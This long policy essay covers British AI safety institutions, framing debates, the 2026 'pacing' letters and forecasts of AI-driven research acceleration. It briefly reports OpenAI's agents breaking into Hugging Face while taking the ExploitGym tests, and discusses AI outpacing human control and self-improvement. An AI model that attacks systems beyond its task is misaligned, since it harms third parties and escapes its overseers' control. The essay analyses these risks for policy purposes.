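| Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 | New name for testing work already under way | Same £100 million; more researchers |
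| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Testing, safety research and sharing information | Taskforce's annual funding to continue to 2030 if still needed; over 30 technical staff by May 2024 |
| AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Adds a crime team, drops bias | No increase announced with the name; over 100 technical staff later that year |
| Budget, October 2026 | Same testing role | £120 million extra |

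The September 2023 renaming changed almost nothing except the name. The remit changed most when it shifted from building models to testing them, which happened while the name stayed the same.

### Control and the tipping point

By autumn 2026 the government was talking about AI mainly as a national security issue. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that before the October budget the government promised to protect infrastructure and public services from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Besides the Institute's £120 million, the package included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that £130 million was for cyber-defence, including a centre that would use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

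On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave much more prominence to loss of control when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His evidence was a letter from the Institute. The letter's writers said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

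The letter makes a factual claim and states how uncertain it is. Framing that claim as a "tipping point" suggests that there is one moment after which it is too late. The letter compares two rates of progress, and if the second is too slow, governments could respond gradually by funding more safety research or slowing development. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* places the tipping point at the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. Whether such a moment will come is a separate factual question, which also divides supporters and critics of deterrence by sabotage.

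Burnham also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he said the attackers had used AI tools. The attack is good evidence that AI helps criminals, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI, since as far as anyone knew the attackers were people using it for their own ends.

His proposals depend less on the survival framing than his speech does. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers, and AI serves good ends such as medicine. If AI never threatened human survival, incident reports and independent checks would still help against hackers and makers of biological weapons. But there would be a weaker case for making the compact the main goal of a G20 presidency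 and for seeking an urgent worldwide agreement.

Both the survival and the security framing rely on the claim that testers can find a danger before it does harm. This requires good tests and access to the models. The Institute wrote in its letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Access is also insecure because Britain has no major AI developer. The Indian Express cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all the models.

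The Institute is nevertheless well funded by international standards. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the Institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Legislation has moved more slowly than spending. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October ministers were still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

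### Why documents are weak evidence of influence

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the survival framing contributed to Britain's policy changes in 2023. She uses a kind of policy analysis that treats ideas, as well as interests and institutions, as causes of government action. She finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. She concludes that the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a distinct form of power.

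In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung asked whose interest a government means when it says "the public". She worried that generative AI would replace people in public conversation and in producing shared knowledge. That harm could be serious without killing anyone, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon would not detect it.

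*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, examines 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018, before the survival framing took hold. The documents came from governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups in the European Union and the United States. Ulnicane and colleagues looked for policy frames, which they define as stories about what needs fixing and how to fix it. In the governance frame, the problem is that a few large companies control AI and neglect what society needs. The remedy is for the state to promote AI, limit its risks and bring the public into decisions. The documents say little about how to stop powerful companies from capturing this process.

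In that earlier diagnosis, the companies' power was the problem. At Bletchley the companies were also part of the remedy, because nobody could test their models without their cooperation. Comparing documents can establish a change like this quite firmly, but not its cause, because documents record the reasons their writers chose to give, not what the writers would have done otherwise.

In Britain, several possible causes coincided. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and its abilities had surprised even some experts. Executives were lobbying ministers, and Sunak wanted a field in which Britain could lead. The release of ChatGPT could have produced both the talk of extinction and the decision to test models, in which case the government might have set up a similar institute without the talk. Chatham House, a British think tank, similarly concludes from its case studies of crises that framing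 helps determine whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a threat that needs an exceptional response. It finds that the outcome also depends on who has authority, whether there are established ways to coordinate and whether the main actors' incentives align.

Close reading of a few texts is even weaker evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: MIRI on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen on the benefits of faster technology, and the Distributed AI Research Institute on present injustices. The comparison clearly shows that the texts call for different policies, but other methods are needed to establish whether any official adopted a policy because of one of them.

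An experiment can answer the causal question because the researcher assigns framings to people at random. With enough people, the groups will be similar in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the framing. Researchers can't randomly assign framings to prime ministers, so the nearest substitutes are dated records of decisions and comparisons with countries that got the same technology but framed it differently. For example, the government committed the £100 million before the meeting of 24 May, so the meeting can't have been a reason for committing it, though it may have affected how the taskforce used it.

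### The distraction objection

Critics say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes this criticism of Britain. He says the Institute's mandate centres on "extreme, hypothetical risks", which he contrasts with the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs. Governments, he argues, write rules for future systems while the laws that protect such workers grow less adequate. He adds that the companies benefit, because people who warn of a catastrophe can present themselves as the only ones able to prevent it.

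The objection combines several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. One is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. For this to be true, hype and investment must have risen, the talk must have caused the rise, and the rise must have drawn attention away from present harms. The paper questions the second step because ChatGPT could have attracted the investment by itself, and the investment could then have made people worry about extinction. It also questions the third, since more investment in AI doesn't have to mean less concern about its harms.

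British policy only partly supports the objection. The government did leave many present harms to existing regulators, but it made that choice in March 2023, before it adopted the survival framing. The clearest case of a present harm being dropped is the removal of bias from the Institute's focus in 2025, which came with the turn to security. The security framing itself favours harms with an attacker, such as fraud or hacking, over those that an employer or a public office causes by using a biased system in good faith.

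Some critics of doomsday talk select harms in much the same way. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they should not distract policymakers. The near-term dangers it listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, most of which would fit a security institute's remit. The paper argues that neither doomsday talk nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the prospects of poorer countries well.

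### Does reading about extinction reduce other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments on a total of 10,800 people, publishing their hypotheses and plans in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research.

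In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years or how large their impact would be.

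As one would expect from the objection, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes relative to the control group. Its last column is the P value adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

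| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
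| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, about 5 per cent of the scale, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance and did not recur in the third. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for the third experiment's estimate, so a fall as large as 0.42 is very unlikely there. But the second experiment differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, rather than all of them. The article does not give separate results for the British participants, so its findings don't rule out that the framing works differently in Britain, where critics have made the charge against an actual institution.

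Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. This makes it hard to defend the simplest form of the distraction objection, which is that reading about extinction stops people from worrying about bias, misinformation and jobs.

Governments differ from survey participants because their attention is limited. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a minister with parliamentary time for one AI bill has to decide what goes into it. The experiments also tested five headlines in one sitting, whereas officials in 2023 heard about extinction for months from people they had reason to trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against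 distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Critics could still use surveys to learn whether voters would punish a minister who neglected present harms, and these results suggest that some might. To learn whether ministers did neglect them, a researcher would have to compare budgets, staff time and the subjects of bills and inquiries before and after the framing changed. Even the £120 million displaced work on bias only if some of it would otherwise have funded that work.

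### Beasts, viruses and data centres

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy preferences is an experiment by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, cited in Maas's review. Participants read a short report, full of statistics, about rising crime in the invented city of Addison, which described crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". When the two versions differed only in the metaphor, 71 per cent of those who read "beast" proposed stronger policing and punishment, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics instead.

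Gerard Steen and two colleagues challenged this in 2014 with four follow-up experiments. They added a version with no metaphor, removed other phrases that might have supported the beast or virus metaphor, and in two of the experiments asked people's opinions before they read the text as well as after. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read.

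Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public views of the listed policies had shifted since the first studies, so the old list no longer separated enforcement from reform. With updated options, they found the effect again. Their explanation may be correct, but an effect that depends on which answers are listed is a poor basis for predicting how the phrase "existential threat" affects a cabinet. The control version with no metaphor was an improvement, because without it nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had increased support for punishment or the virus metaphor had reduced it.

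Longer messages with more information can have large effects, but do not always. In the experiment on the AI arms race, only Musk's warning of war clearly changed opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy and speeds the move away from fossil fuels, others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. Whether a text was attributed to a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

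On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average. The positive text raised this rating by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, a gap of about 50 points between the two texts. The gap in support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was only about 10 points. That support averaged about 42 in the control group, rose by 5.4 after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one, though the fall was not statistically significant. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the positive text, perhaps because that text was about the energy efficiency of buildings.

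The negative text was about AI in general, so the two groups' texts differed in topic as well as in which side they presented. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the asymmetry in their results. Their texts also gave people information, some of it probably new to them, whereas "beast" and "virus" gave no information about Addison. Headlines about extinction are closer to the environmental texts, since they report experts' fears as well as suggesting a way to think about AI. A reader who becomes more worried after seeing them may have changed perspective, or may have learned that some experts are worried.

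## AI policy as a question of speed: pause, pace and brakes

In 2026, people who feared AI mostly asked for a change of speed. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, said competition leads companies and countries to "push the accelerator all the way down". Gene Munster, an investor who doubted that anyone would slow much, compared the proposed slowdown to going from 200 mph to 195, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Both men picture AI as a vehicle on a road that already exists, which makes policy a choice between accelerating and braking.

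Framing AI policy as a question of speed suits some problems well. If it takes three months to test a model for dangerous behaviour and a new model appears every six weeks, the problem is the mismatch in speed. A mismatch can be fixed by speeding up the slower process or slowing down the faster one. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, blamed slow political institutions, which he compared to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, but by September he wanted AI to slow down.

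### Journeys and races in 300,000 words

People described AI in terms of movement long before 2026. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined about 300,000 words on AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the sample came from committee hearings, and he used social media comments on the proceedings to represent the public. The four dominant frames were journey, race (which he treats as a kind of journey), war and building.

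Civil servants mostly used the language of a journey, with paths, steps and milestones, but seldom said where the path led. Companies spoke of a race, which has a prize. Stone thinks legislators hear the two as the same message, although only the companies have named a goal. He adds that because the rules of a race exist to make the winner legitimate, nobody asks whether to run. Campaigners often used the language of war but could not agree on an enemy. Stone thinks the public then settles on a foreign state as the enemy and ends up wanting its own country's companies to win.

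In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) built a list of 49 frames by sorting 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database into groups and comparing the groups with the labels in 82 earlier studies. A shared list makes studies easier to compare, but the sorting takes judgment. For example, he filed "the path of a boat" under journey, though it could have gone under machine. He has not tested whether other people would sort the metaphors as he did, and he used only publications in English.

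The 2024 talk gives no count for each frame, so readers can't easily check how much the four frames dominated. It also has no baseline for comparison. English speakers describe almost any project as a journey, and they might do the same in hearings on pensions. Stone's claim about the public is weaker still, because comments show how people talk, not what persuaded them. He supports the claim with the beast and virus experiment, but Steen and his colleagues could not find its effect.

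### Three requests

According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 that asked all AI companies to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Signers included Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sam Altman objected that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

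*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July, asked for much less. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun human control, and that no company or country could reasonably slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed by early August, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day, saying that preaching doom and centralising regulation was itself more dangerous. Meta's own chief scientist, however, had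 signed the letter.

Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. But he argued that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

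Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Other critics attacked Amodei's motives. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal "self-serving" in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," and said they could agree not to build superintelligence if they feared it. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing a "ninja move". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called it a "Cold War tactic".

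### Whether the word made the difference

The idea of slowing AI had far more support inside the industry in 2026 than in 2023, and some people credit the change in wording from "pause" to "pace". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks "pace" let more people sign the letter. He also credits the vague description of the danger and the decision to ask only for preparation. Nate Soares of MIRI called "pace" a "weasel-word" and would have written that society may need the option to stop. Zvi agreed with him on the substance but thought "stop" would have lost many signatures.

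The signers disagreed with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be needed, while a colleague who signed said he was not in favour of stopping. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sawyer probably would not have signed a demand for an immediate halt, but he might have signed a request for tools to *pause* AI if necessary, since that too would have left the decision for later. The 2026 letter changed both the word and the request, so its success can't show which change mattered.

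There is some evidence against using the word "pause". The 2023 letter said that it did not mean a pause in AI development generally, and many of its signers later told interviewers that they had neither expected nor advocated a pause. But in a YouGov poll that April, 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause. The word seems to have put off executives more than anyone else, though even they use it about their own decisions, and companies will evidently accept a pause if they choose when it starts and ends. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A month later, Altman insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

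The other explanation is that events changed people's minds. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The other is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. This explanation depends on the order of events. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* the writer Jasmine Sun remembered the letter as coming before the hack, but Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, places OpenAI's disclosure a week before the letter. OpenAI's August announcement came too late to explain the July signatures, though it may have contributed to Amodei's essay. But not everything began with the hack. Huxiu reports that about two weeks before the letter, and so before OpenAI's disclosure, Hassabis had proposed an American-led body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

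Zvi's case suggests that the July letter's modest request mattered most. Before the hack, he opposed forcing companies to slow down but already wanted governments to prepare for it, so he could have endorsed the letter even if no incident had occurred. Amodei asks for more in his September essay, and events probably mattered more there.

The dates of the signatures would help settle the matter. If hundreds of employees signed before OpenAI's disclosure, the disclosure can't have prompted them to sign. A survey experiment could separately measure the effects of the word used, the action requested and the mention of the hack. Researchers would randomly show AI workers one of eight versions of a letter, which would say "pause" or "pace", ask for action now or for preparation, and either mention the hack or leave it out.

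The signatures by company are less help. Zvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

If being close to the incident had determined who signed, OpenAI should have come first. But people who worry about AI safety may choose to work at Anthropic, which could hide an effect of the hack.

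### What "pace" leaves open

People who agree on the word "pacing" mean different things by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Altman means progress that is slower than it could be because safety work is costly. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

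Musk's version would address neither of Amodei's reasons. A company could keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. The Decoder also reports that one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had not been released. In Frigg and Nguyen's terms, Musk and Amodei both accept the phrase but interpret it with different keys.

A speed limit on AI also requires a way to measure speed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". There may not be a single frontier to measure, since a model can improve quickly at hacking and slowly at biology. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate. A general speed limit could fail to address that specific use while delaying research on new drugs.

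The brake metaphor also assumes that someone controls the brake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every company slowed by the same proportion, the leading companies would stay ahead. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading companies, writing, "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective." These objections are a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but they do not show that limits are unnecessary. Amodei himself wants government help with coordination, partly because competition law could prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

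The speed framing is least helpful for thinking about protective technology. Suppose that AI will make a new kind of biological attack possible in 12 months, and that defences against it will take 24 months (both numbers are invented). People would then be unprotected for 12 months. The table shows how the length of this gap changes under different policies.

| What changes | Attack possible | Defences ready | Months unprotected |
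|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 |
| AI and defences both go at half speed | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 |
| Only AI goes at half speed | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 |
| AI goes at half speed, and half the work on defences depends on it | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 |
| Only defences speed up, to double speed | Month 12 | Month 12 | 0 |

Slowing everything to half speed delays the danger but doubles the time that people spend unprotected. Slowing AI alone works only if the defences don't depend much on better AI. Amodei expects alignment research to benefit from a delay because researchers already have plenty to study in today's models. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that vaccine development would benefit too.

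### Framings by direction

The last row of the table is a policy that is easy to overlook when the choice is framed as faster or slower. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. It focuses mainly on the order in which technologies arrive. Governments can act on this even if they cannot slow AI, for example by paying for air filtration before anyone can misuse AI to design a virus.

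Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a related idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though he said the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wanted to speed up technologies that help defenders, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for judging what is true online. Buterin feared concentrated power as well as dangerous technology, so, unlike Bostrom, he made avoiding reliance on a powerful authority central to his proposal. A worldwide AI licensing body might therefore worry him even if it satisfied Bostrom's principle.

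Both proposals require people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance, which is fairly easy for air filters but hard for AI. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the July letter, warned that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. A company can use the same skill to repair its own programs. Whether such an agent protects anyone depends on who gets it first, so a funder who judges only the technology could end up paying for an attack. Song's example came from a set of tests called ExploitGym, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking those tests.

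Defensive acceleration also works only if defences arrive in time. If an attack is cheap and the defence requires new equipment in every building, more money may not be enough, and someone may also have to delay the attack. Buterin came to accept this possibility, and in a 2025 follow-up he suggested that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

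In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that developers need to steer as well as slow down. His five principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he lists separately from pacing the frontier. These limits would affect direction as well as speed, because they would restrict using AI to build more powerful AI but still let people use existing models to design vaccines or repair software.

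## A century of progress in a decade

The debate about pacing mostly concerns how fast AI improves, but better AI could also speed up the rest of science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They use the phrase "a century in a decade" for both a thought experiment about history and a forecast. The thought experiment resembles one of Camp's just-so stories, but the forecast is a factual claim and the source of most of the urgency in their advice.

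### The compressed century

The thought experiment imagines that everything people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

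If human thought also sped up tenfold, the same events would happen faster. The danger comes from what doesn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in 2020 it held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in 150.

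The missile crisis is a slightly awkward example because better technology would have let Soviet crews ready their missiles sooner but would not necessarily have made the two leaders answer each other's letters sooner. A faster century would shorten some deadlines but not others, and the thought experiment can't show which ones.

### From AI workers to new technology

The forecast covers a decade that starts soon after AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse call "parity". They assume that nobody agrees to slow AI down.

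MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with growth rates as of early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. They estimate that running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper each year, and that the computing power companies had for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these last two trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before.

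Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Since 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400 per cent, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster. The ratio falls to roughly 80 when comparing doubling times, because AI effort would double about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years. Either way, AI would be doing nearly all the research soon after its effort matched human effort.

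The paper describes two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and other improvements slow down, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (One passage gives ten billion, but the paper's table and growth model use ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

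To get from research effort to technology, they use a standard model from growth economics:

Ȧ/A = αS^λA^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A its growth rate, S research effort and α a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

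To make technology grow ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), which is about 21.5. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over ten years, that comes to 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times the original effort. In the conservative scenario, effort reaches ten million times its original level, which in this model yields more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

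| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms improve at the stated rates | Measured, with wide margins of error |
| Human research effort grows 4 per cent a year | Measured |
| AI research effort grows 25-fold a year | Extrapolated from the trends in cost and computing power |
| AI reaches parity within two decades | Judged "likely", partly from test scores |
| Effort then grows at least fivefold a year for a decade | Extrapolated, with a judged allowance for slowing |
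| About 620 times the effort gives a century in a decade | Extrapolated from economic history |
| Slow experiments do not prevent this | Judged |

The model extrapolates a long way from economic history. Its estimates come from a period when research effort rose roughly 20-fold over 90 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to a ten million-fold rise over 10 years.

### Experiments that take time

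Research also needs laboratories, equipment and trials, and more analysts can't make a patient respond to a drug any sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that thinking accounts for 70 per cent of research effort and that physical resources do not grow. They conclude that thinking would have to grow about 10,000-fold, which is still far less than the growth in their conservative scenario.

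MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why experiments would not be a tighter limit. Mathematics, computing and simulation could advance a great deal even if drug development stood still. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments, and they could reuse old data. High returns would also attract investment in new laboratories. Overall, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

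Their formula is optimistic, however, because it lets additional thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. In a footnote they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic formula, in which technological growth depends on the logarithm of research effort because additional researchers eventually can only wait for experiments that must run one after another. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then takes annual growth from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent if ideas do not get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they concede that the case is "no longer" clear.

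Restoring that difficulty, with β still at 2.4, gives only about 35 years of progress in the decade. Even the aggressive scenario gives less than 50. The choice of formula therefore matters more than whether research effort grows ten million-fold or a hundred trillion-fold, and nobody has data from an economy where research effort grew by either amount.

### What AI has done for AI research

The best evidence so far comes from the companies that build AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models write 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before it released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several similar reports. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its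 staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

These reports show that AI researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster they make discoveries. A company can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

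Tests show faster progress than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They cited a trend in which the length of task that AI could complete doubled every seven months. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, puts that length at 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The length rose 18-fold between models released about 14 months apart, compared with the fourfold rise the older trend would have given. This faster pace makes early parity more plausible, though a researcher also has to choose which tasks are worth doing.

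MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that AI would keep accelerating its own progress through better software at roughly even. Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which progress would accelerate even if companies added no more people or chips. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows (about 1, on 2024 data)
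- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable (unknown)
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve (about 6.5)

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The unknown quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overrate their own gains and labour is only part of research. But the 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and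 colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), where the lead author works, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

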